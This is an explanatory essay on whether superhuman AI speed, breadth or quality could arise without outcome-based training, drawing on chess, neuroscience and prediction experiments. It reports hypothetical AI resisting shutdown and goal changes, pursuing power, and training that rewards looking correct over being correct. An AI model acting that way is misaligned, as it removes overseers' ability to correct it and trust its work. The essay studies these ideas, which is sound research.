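# Which forms of superhuman capability could arise without outcome-based training

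## What are the forms of superhuman capability, and what is outcome-based training?

The standard definition of a superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The third chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could exceed ours: it could be faster, it could consist of a great many minds working together, or it could think better. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, have since shown a fourth advantage, a working knowledge of nearly everything. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numerical weights in a network until its outputs score well on some measure. Some measures compare the output with text that a person wrote, while others depend on the output's results, such as a won game or a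 program that runs. Training on the second kind of measure is called outcome-based, and researchers disagree about how much superhuman capability could arise without it.

The disagreement matters because of an older argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach has a reason to stay switched on so that it can keep counting, and a reason to keep anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom added that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. Stephen Omohundro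 had already made the point in a talk on what he called the basic AI drives, which Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He warned that a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any drive to do so. The term "instrumental drives" is still used for tendencies to gain power, gather resources or avoid shutdown because these help with almost any goal.

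Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that machines will disempower humanity. Other critics accept that goals produce drives but ask where a machine would get the goals. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", but training can develop these abilities separately. A system could become very good at prediction without being shaped to bring about ends. Alec Harris (2026) argues along these lines in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, holding that the pressure toward power-seeking is absent when a model learns to predict text and arises when developers reward a model for completing long tasks.

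This relocation of the problem is reassuring only if AI can become superhuman without the rewards. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, thinks it can't. He sees two workable explanations of how an AI could accomplish impressive feats: imitating people, and consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default. But he expects imitation to stay close to what people already know, so anyone who wants superintelligence will eventually turn to consequentialism. If he is right, intelligence and dangerous drives are separable in principle but arrive together in practice. However, his claim is about a system that can found companies and invent new sciences unaided, and a machine can be superhuman in less demanding ways.

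### Speed, numbers, quality and breadth

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a translator would have this advantage if she could translate a long novel in a morning instead of a year, with the same quality. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 5*, her reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

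A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many general domains. An airline shows the same principle on a modest scale, since no single employee could schedule the crews, maintain the engines and fly the planes. A collective improves when it gains members or when someone organises the members better, and it does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Oddly, Bostrom measures speed and quality superintelligence against a human mind but requires a collective to beat "any current cognitive system", which includes present-day companies and scientific fields. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader found it hard to see how a threshold that moves as institutions improve could be very useful in an argument, and another observed that humanity as a whole is already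 superintelligent compared with any single person. Under Bostrom's definition, a thousand machine copies of a competent engineer would have to outperform the best engineering organisations by a wide margin, not just one engineer.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, whether or not it is better at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A dog living in a railway station could see the timetable every day and never learn when the trains leave, and giving it more time or adding more dogs would not help. Quality is also the hardest form to measure. A tenfold increase in speed has a clear meaning, but Grace notes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor.

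Superhuman breadth, which is not on Bostrom's list, means competence across more fields than any one person could master, without necessarily exceeding the best person in any of them. An example would be a family doctor who could also draft a will, repair a gearbox, read Sanskrit and teach organic chemistry, each about as well as an ordinary professional. Breadth is close to the reverse of what *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls a savant, a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, as a pocket calculator does. The paper draws human ability as a circle, equally good in twenty domains, with the savant extending beyond it in two. No real person is equally good in all twenty. Most people reach a professional standard in one or two and fall far short in the rest, so a machine that only filled the circle would already have broader competence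 than anyone alive.

Breadth is better treated as separate from quality, though some papers combine them. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limits to keep a machine at human level, and considers ten gigabytes of storage too much because a system with an offline copy of Wikipedia would be qualitatively superintelligent, in the sense of having direct access to all human knowledge. But somebody already understands each article in an encyclopedia, so having all of them does not by itself allow a thought that people cannot have. Breadth is also what one would most expect from a system that has read everything. Whether such a system is superhuman in quality too is a question that needs evidence, and counting breadth as quality would settle it by definition.

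Bostrom also distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of each form of superintelligence. Direct reach is what a form can do itself, and it differs between forms because each is suited to different tasks. Indirect reach is what a form can do by first building another form. For example, a mind of ordinary human quality that ran ten thousand times faster could not have thoughts beyond the ability of people today, but it could spend centuries of its own time on AI research and build a mind that could. Bostrom concludes that the forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. However, the fast mind might build its cleverer successor by training it on results, so quality superintelligence reached through speed could still require outcome-based training. A claim that a form can arise without such training is therefore about its direct reach.

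Grace doubts that the forms on the list are all the same kind of thing. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, and an intelligent system can likewise do the same thinking faster or do better thinking. Collective intelligence seems to her more like a means to those improvements than a further improvement alongside them, though she allows that it may have benefits she has not thought of. The task must be split into parts, the parts must communicate, and no single piece of work gets done as quickly as one fast mind would do it. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Grace infers that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. She considers the objection that groups bring together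 people with different knowledge and approaches, but sets it aside because one fast system could take up different approaches at different times. This reply assumes that the fast system is broad. If she is right about collectives, whether they need outcome-based training depends on what they are supposed to deliver. A collective meant only to produce more output per day may need very little that its members lack, while one meant to produce better thoughts faces whatever obstacle stands in the way of quality.

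### Four signals that can change a model's weights

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights determine those probabilities. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, called the gradient, and repeats this many times. This procedure is mostly the same for any score, so the important difference between training methods is the information the score contains. Computer programming is a convenient example because all four main training signals apply to it.

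**Next-token prediction** is the signal in pretraining, the first and largest stage. The score for a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ is

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It rises when the model gives more probability to the token that in fact came next, for instance the next symbol in a program that somebody has already published. The information is the existing text. The model's own outputs play no part, since the procedure always feeds in the document's tokens and never the model's guesses. Harris describes such training as consequence-blind, and locates the reason in the mathematics: the gradient does not flow back through the earlier tokens, which count as constants. Suppose that a model could make its task easier by steering a document toward dull and repetitive prose. Its later predictions would improve, but nothing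 in training would reward the steering. The blindness concerns the pressure on the weights and not what the text is about. A model that continues a story about a schemer will write scheming dialogue, because that is what such stories contain.

**Imitation learning** uses the same formula on a different kind of data. Developers collect situations together with what a demonstrator did in each, such as a bug report and an experienced programmer's repair, and train the model to produce the repair when it sees the report. They usually call this supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from the demonstrator's behaviour, and again the consequences of its own output play no part in training. But the demonstrator's behaviour reflects the consequences of many human actions. The programmer's repair survived testing, and she learned her trade from repairs that did not. Byrnes stresses that humans built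 language, science and industry without being given training data, by acting and finding out what worked. An imitator benefits from these trials without running them. This is a reason to expect a great deal from imitation, but it also raises the question of what an imitator can do where humans have run no trials.

**Process-based reward** trains the model on its own outputs. The model proposes an action, an overseer judges the action itself, and the judgement updates the weights. In the programming case, a senior engineer reads the code and marks it without running it. The engineer may try to predict what the code would do, but can reward only the merits they can see, and the actual results of running it don't affect the score. The output can still influence the score through its effect on the overseer. Code that looks right earns the same mark as code that is right, so training can favour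 looking right over being right. Process-based reward is therefore less cleanly separated from outcomes than imitation is, but it still falls outside the definition of outcome-based training. Much of the training that makes chatbots agreeable is process-based, as long as the raters who compare two answers judge the text without testing the advice.

**Outcome-based reward** waits for the result. The engineer is gone, and a machine runs the tests. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, give a simplified objective for the version now common in language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

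$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(y, y^*)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a complete response drawn from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $f$ is a verifier that scores the response against a criterion $y^*$. In mathematics the verifier may check that the final answer is equivalent to the known one, and in coding it may execute the program against tests. Training raises the average score by following the gradient

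$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y, y^*)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm is a sum over all the tokens in the response, so an early step in a derivation becomes more probable because of the answer it led to, perhaps thousands of tokens later. Nobody has to approve or understand the step. The training information is the result, so training depends by design on the consequences of the model's own outputs.

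How much outcome-based training differs from imitation depends heavily on the length of the chain between output and result. If the response is a single token and only one token is correct, $J$ is the probability of that token, and its gradient is the imitation gradient multiplied by a positive number. Rewarding the result and copying the right answer then push the weights in the same direction. The two diverge as the chain grows, because many routes then lead to a good result and the verifier scores them equally. Harris makes the related point that an action's intrinsic merits dominate over short tasks, while its instrumental effects dominate over long ones.

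These distinctions don't match the term "reinforcement learning" exactly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists learning from consequences among the field's central questions, and the usual examples are outcome-based. But a developer can compute a reward from anything. Training with process-based reward is also reinforcement learning, and a reward equal to the accuracy of next-token prediction would turn reinforcement learning back into pretraining. Developers can also use more than one signal. OLMo-3-7B-Think, the open model that Alparslan and colleagues studied, went through pretraining, imitation, preference comparisons, and finally outcome-based reward. During that last stage, the rate of answers showing instrumental reasoning first rose and then fell below its level after imitation.

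### Borderline cases

Real training pipelines mix these signals, so "without outcome-based training" can have a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, the results of machine outputs do not affect the weights, the training data, a teacher model or the choice of answers when the system runs. In the loose sense, the results of a model's own outputs never change its weights, but results may be used elsewhere.

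| Case | Do results of the model's own outputs change its weights? | Where else do results enter? | Without outcome-based training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model only on those of its own answers that proved correct | Yes, through the choice of examples | Nowhere else | No, in either sense |
| Distillation from an outcome-trained teacher | No | The teacher's weights | Loose sense only |
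| Run-time search with a checker | No | The choice among finished candidates | Loose sense only |
| A "base" model whose data contain text by outcome-trained models | No | Part of the training text | Loose sense only |

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is a form of outcome-based training, even though the model learns by imitating examples. A checker discards the incorrect answers, which amounts to giving a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for an incorrect one. For any given problem, the average gradient on the remaining answers equals $\nabla J / J$, where $J$ is the model's success rate, so the first training step goes in exactly the same direction as it would with outcome-based reward. Training on correct answers written by people, however, is ordinary imitation of well-chosen demonstrators.

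Distillation means training one model to copy the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure. A student that copies an outcome-trained teacher passes the loose test only on a technicality, because its skill still comes indirectly from outcome-based training. Such a student can show what a system that learned its skill by copying is like, which bears on the question of drives, but it doesn't show that the skill could first have been reached without outcome-based training.

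Run-time search fits the loose category better. For example, a model writes a thousand candidate programs, a checker runs them all, and the user receives one that works. The model's weights don't change, so it has no more tendency to aim at results than before, even though the system as a whole selects for them. Run-time search stays in the loose category only while the winning programs are discarded after use. If developers train the model on those programs, or train its successor on them in a repeating loop, the method belongs in the first row of the table.

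Base models have been through pretraining and nothing further, but they can still be influenced by outcome-based training, to varying degrees, through their data. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, which now holds a great deal of writing by models that were trained on outcomes. Even older collections can include games by chess and Go programs that learned by winning. No model would count as free of outcome-based training in the strict sense without two allowances. The first is to exclude the results of human actions, since there would be no text worth learning from without them. The second is to ignore that developers compare finished models on benchmarks and keep the recipes that score well, because this selection conveys very little information compared with the training itself. With those allowances, a base model from before the spread of chatbots comes close to the strict sense.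 A recent one may owe part of its skill at step-by-step solutions to text from other models that were trained on whether their answers were correct.

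## Can a model trained only to imitate know and do more than the people it imitates?

A model trained only to imitate can sometimes score higher than every source that produced its training data. Pretraining and imitation learning reward a model for matching text that people wrote, so one would expect it to play chess like the players in its data and answer medical questions like the doctors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out when a model can instead surpass all its sources, which they call "transcendence".

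Their setting has $k$ experts. Faced with a situation $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ makes the response $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Each situation in the training data comes with a response from one expert, chosen at random. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the average of the experts:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A reward measures how good each response is, but training never uses it. It only lets the researchers compare the model with the experts afterwards. If $R$ stands for the average reward over a set of test situations, then

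$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the model never beats the best expert. It behaves like a chess team that draws lots before every move to decide who plays it, which can't be stronger than its best player alone.

### Removing errors by majority vote

This limit applies to a model that samples from its learned probabilities as they stand. The software that runs a language model also has a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes a learned probability $q(y)$ into

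$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls toward zero, nearly all the probability shifts to the most probable response. The learned probabilities reflect how often the experts chose each response, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote among the experts and giving the most popular response. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when the responses chosen by this vote are better on average than the best expert's.

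For example, suppose a chess position has 21 legal moves and one of them is best. A player finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of the other twenty at random. A model trained on this player's games gives the best move a probability of 50% and each of the others 2.5%. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the model is right half the time, like the player. At 0.5 it is right about 95% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. A temperature near zero would work even if the player found the best move only one time in ten, because each particular mistake would still be rarer than the best move.

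Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, so the model plays worse in positions where most players make the same mistake. Suppose that six players in ten grab a pawn that turns out to be a trap, three find the best move, and one does something else. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 30% of the time. Near zero, it takes the pawn almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models, with 50 million weights each, on chess games from a collection of about a billion played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. A player rated 500 rating points above an opponent should take about 95% of the game points. The training data presented each game as a string of characters, without a board or the rules. To rate the models, the researchers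 had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The gains came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average across the positions in 100 games, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

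Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they found that stronger players' choices in common positions were spread less widely over the legal moves. However, nearly every position from the middle of a game is unique, so this measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. It also doesn't show whether players make the same mistakes, only how varied their moves are. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond that rating whatever human games it trains on.

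The experiment satisfies even the strict sense of "without outcome-based training". The games were played by humans, and lowering the temperature doesn't involve checking any results. Each transcript ends with the result of the game, but the model only learned to predict that result, and training did not reward moves for leading to a win. Because the result comes after all the moves, the model could not use it when predicting them. At most, learning to predict the result may have helped the network keep track of who was ahead.

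Lowering the temperature is the simplest form of sharpening, which means making a model's likely outputs even more likely. Sharpening may also account for part of what outcome-based training does for reasoning models. It can only promote responses that already have some probability under the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability. The chess results are consistent with this, since a model that plays at a 1500 rating after learning from 1000-rated players is still far weaker than many people.

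### Choosing among experts and combining them

The proof that an average cannot beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond to every situation. But lawyers write more about law, and doctors write more about medicine. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and describes three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. Skill denoising is the vote described above. Skill selection means answering each question as the people who know about it would. Skill generalisation means combining what different people know into an answer none of them could have given.

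Selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, a doctor is the reverse, and a test asks equally about both. Each scores 50%. If 90% of the writing about law is by the lawyer and 90% of the writing about medicine is by the doctor, a model that samples from the average of this text scores 90%. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, $a$ and $b$, a model can surpass both in this way only if

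$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $r_x$ is an expert's average reward on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ came from expert $a$. In words, people who write more about a subject must tend to be better at it.

To test all three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people, places and things, so that no model could have been trained on them before. Each simulated expert knew part of the network and wrote short paragraphs based on what it knew or wrongly believed. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete factual sentences.

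| Route | What the simulated experts were like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Each knew as little as 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest | Over 80% correct with 100 experts at temperature zero; close to the experts' own level at temperature 1 |
| Selection | Each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some subjects, and wrote more about those subjects | Nearly 100% correct with enough experts |
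| Generalisation | Each knew one subject, and the questions needed a fact from each of two subjects | 34% correct, against 20% for guessing from word associations |

The researchers in the selection experiment varied how strictly the experts kept to their own subjects, and the model did better the more strictly they did. Selection should therefore fail in real text when most of the writing on a subject comes from people who are wrong about it in the same way, as with some popular misconceptions. The model will then learn the misconception.

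Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know which country a violinist was born in and another might know that country's capital, but nobody in the data knew the capital of the violinist's birth country. The model had to supply it. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from failing to connect them. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples of connected facts from within one subject, reaching 34% with all 80,000 available. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised it to 37%.

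Letting the model write out its intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, raised accuracy above 60%. Once the model has written the name of the country, each remaining step is a fact that some expert knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection. It also means a model can combine steps that somebody in its data could have taken to reach conclusions that nobody in its data had reached.

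They also say that their framework does not capture skill discovery, which means acquiring an ability that no source has. Two projects from 2026 came closer to testing it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then gave models of this kind a few example programs in Python and asked for new ones, allowing each model 100 attempts per problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This small change suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Success grew slowly with the amount of training and remained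 far below that of equivalent models trained on the web. The model also showed a little knowledge of the Second World War, so some later text had slipped into the collection.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* what kind of training data helps a model propose true things that are not in the data. In one task, they trained models on a November 2024 snapshot of a database of known materials. The models then had to name materials added between then and September 2025, given the chemical elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal. In another task, the models had to find the single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified pattern of activity in three types of cell. During training, the models first imitated correct examples and then imitated worked reasoning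 from another AI model.

The models recovered more unseen materials and DNA changes when more of their training examples were one of a kind. An old statistical idea explains why. If a tenth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net belong to species she has caught only once, roughly one in ten of her next catches will be a species new to her. A collection full of single examples suggests that much remains unseen, and a model that has learned the collection well gives more probability to things outside it. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked that variety alone did not explain the effect by holding the number of different chemical systems at 5,000 while changing how many appeared only once. Training the models on the same data three or five times removed the effect.

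More discoveries came with more false proposals. If a plausible new candidate has a probability $\gamma$ of being true, a model that proposes such candidates can expect $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ true ones for every false one. With $\gamma$ at one in five, it makes on average four false proposals for each discovery, and someone has to check which are true. The experiment also doesn't show discovery by imitation from start to finish. The models had already been trained further after pretraining, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the worked reasoning, so the results pass at most the loose test. Imitation contributed better guesses about problems that the researchers had already specified in detail. Whether it can produce an entirely new field or method is a harder question.

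### Breadth as selection on a large scale

Superhuman breadth requires much less than discovery, because the model only has to match competent people in many fields at once, and selection is enough for that. In the selection experiment, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but a model trained on their writing knew nearly all of them. A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky in one conversation draws on the knowledge of many real authors in the same way.

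The main requirement is a great deal of reading. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained its openly available model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, a person would need more than 100,000 years to read that much. A model also retains rare facts from its reading much better than a person would.

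In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt that outcome-based training could have produced the same breadth. He compares how much information imitation and outcome-based training offer per token processed. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most information one token of text could provide. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most of what comes next, and Ord estimates that each token then offers about 3 bits.

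A reward for success at the end of a task offers far less. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and falls to about 0.08 bits for a model that succeeds 99% of the time. Meanwhile the model may have written 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem, or a million to finish a long programming task. Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text would have offered about 30,000 bits by Ord's estimate, compared with one bit at most from the reward.

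A model trained to predict text can learn from a sentence in an encyclopedia that a certain composer was born on 9 March. A model that learned only from rewards would have to guess the date, with one chance in 365 of being right, and each wrong guess would rule out only one date. It would then have to repeat this for every composer, river and chemical compound. The model trained on prediction learns such facts as it reads, including ones that no developer thought of testing.

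Ord notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a developer can give partial credit, which carries more information than a simple pass or fail. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a website is of very little use, while knowing whether an approach solved the problem is nearly always useful. These points help explain how outcome-based training can improve mathematics and programming so much with so little information, but they do less to explain how it could teach Ming dynasty politics, fashion and particle physics together. Ord thinks that rewards teach narrow tasks in great depth and that prediction provides the breadth. He recalls that DeepMind trained game-playing programs on results until they were far better than people at Go, but that such a program still couldn't play noughts and crosses.

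### Contests of prediction between models and people

If models gain breadth from prediction, they should predict better than people wherever wide knowledge helps. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having sixty people read a passage from the web and guess each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat all of them. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap arose because people were unfamiliar with how models split text into tokens. Counting only whole-word tokens shrank the gap considerably, but it also removed many of the rare names that models predict well.

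Training does not ask a model for a single best guess, so the researchers also compared probabilities. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Instead, players saw two candidates, the real next token and one that a small model had suggested, and said how likely each was to be the real one. If $r(x, y \mid c)$ is how many times likelier a player finds token $x$ than the true token $y$ after the text $c$, then the player's probability for the true token is

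$$h(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x, y \mid c)}.$$

The researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of candidates. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. The estimate is rough because people are bad at expressing exact probabilities and they could choose from only eleven in the game, so the contest of single guesses is better evidence.

Both contests measured a narrow ability, and the same people wrote much better prose than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good predictor could still be poor at planning.

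Research on reading supports the stored-knowledge explanation. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word of a text is, because people read predictable words faster. For years, better models gave estimates that matched human reading times more closely. From about 2022, further improvement made the match worse. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory. Given a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", which many readers don't expect. Such names are much less predictable for people than for models, and the difference is greater for larger models. Models also retain the exact wording of everything earlier in a text, so a repeated passage is highly predictable to them. These advantages of memory are much better evidence of superhuman breadth than of superhuman quality.

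Predicting the results of new experiments would be more impressive than predicting words. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Each question pairs a real summary with a version in which the test's creators changed the results but kept the text coherent, and the task is to pick the real one. The researchers counted the version whose text a model predicted better as its choice. Models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would average 50%. The experts' accuracy rose only to 66.2% on the fifth of answers where they claimed the most knowledge of the topic.

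On BrainBench, base models did better than versions of the same models with further training for conversation, so their advantage over the neuroscientists came from pretraining. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods. People and models found different questions hard, which suggests that the models were not simply better at doing what the experts did. *Beyond Human-Like Processing (2024)* reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excel at the test. A model can apparently learn the regularities that connect methods with results without reading in anything like the way a person does.

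Later tests have produced less favorable results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models predicted which of two AI research ideas would work better. Leading off-the-shelf models of the time did no better than chance, even with help finding relevant papers. On a hard subset of 45 pairs, groups of five human specialists were right only 48.9% of the time, despite spending more than 45 minutes on each prediction.

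*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Many questions required a number or an explanation rather than a multiple-choice answer. The 15 models, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts were better at judging when they would be right. Their accuracy was about 5% when they thought the outcome impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it very predictable. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy.

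On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models that had been through further training to rate themselves. A model may therefore have useful information about its own reliability that it does not report when asked. SciPredict is also harder, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from how confidence was measured.

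SciPredict also found a gap between having knowledge and using it. The models could answer questions about more than 70% of the background facts that experts had collected for the tasks. Yet most models predicted better when Sehwag and colleagues gave them the facts they already knew. When the models wrote their own background notes, their predictions usually got worse. The simulated-expert experiments showed a similar weakness. The model knew nearly every individual fact but often failed to combine two of them. Someone who uses a model with broad knowledge may still need to know which part of that knowledge matters.

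A base model is also limited in practice because it continues text and does not reliably follow requests, but fixing this doesn't require outcome-based training. To turn their pre-1931 model into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it to imitate questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its replies, and trained it toward the ones the judge preferred. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The second step is process-based reward, but the judge's own skill comes partly from outcome-based training, so the finished assistant passes only the loose test. The assistant's knowledge comes almost entirely from old books and newspapers.

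A model trained to imitate text gains breadth only in what people have written down. A manual explains how a gearbox works, but a mechanic may recognise a worn bearing by a sound that nobody has described well. A lawyer's published arguments leave out most of the drafts and phone calls behind them. In such work, the model has fewer experts to learn from, however much text it is trained on.

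## Can a system be superhumanly fast without outcome-based training?

Speed comes mostly from hardware and engineering, so a company can make a model faster without retraining it. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds up to 14 times the standard, and Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports no loss of quality. GPT-5.6 Sol had been through outcome-based training, but the extra speed came from the chips, and faster chips would speed up a base model too.

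*Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's argument that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. His example is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. At ten thousand times normal speed, an emulated student would finish a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours. Nobody would need to train the emulation with rewards, because its abilities would come from the brain it copies. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. Simulating one neuron takes a great many component operations, so the ratio of ten million is closer to an upper limit on the speedup than a forecast of it.

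Language models already write much faster than people do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a speed of 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's leading public model at its most thorough setting, and OpenAI's fast service reaches up to 750. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| An adult typing | about 40 |
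| An adult speaking | about 150 |
| An adult reading silently | about 250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at its most thorough setting | about 4,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | up to about 34,000 |

These figures exaggerate the advantage, because the models write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude Fable 5.2 took almost four minutes to produce the first token of an answer, and about 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's collection of benchmarks. The time to finish a task is a fairer measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled people on the software tasks they complete. This is partly because the agents type fast, but they also take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and their broad knowledge leaves them less to look up.

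### Waiting for the rest of the world

A faster mind still has to wait for things it can't speed up. Suppose that a laboratory project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for cells to grow. A mind a thousand times faster does the thinking in a little over two hours, but the cells still need their ten days. The project as a whole goes only about ten times faster. In general, if a fraction $w$ of the work is waiting and the rest speeds up by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by

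$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}.$$

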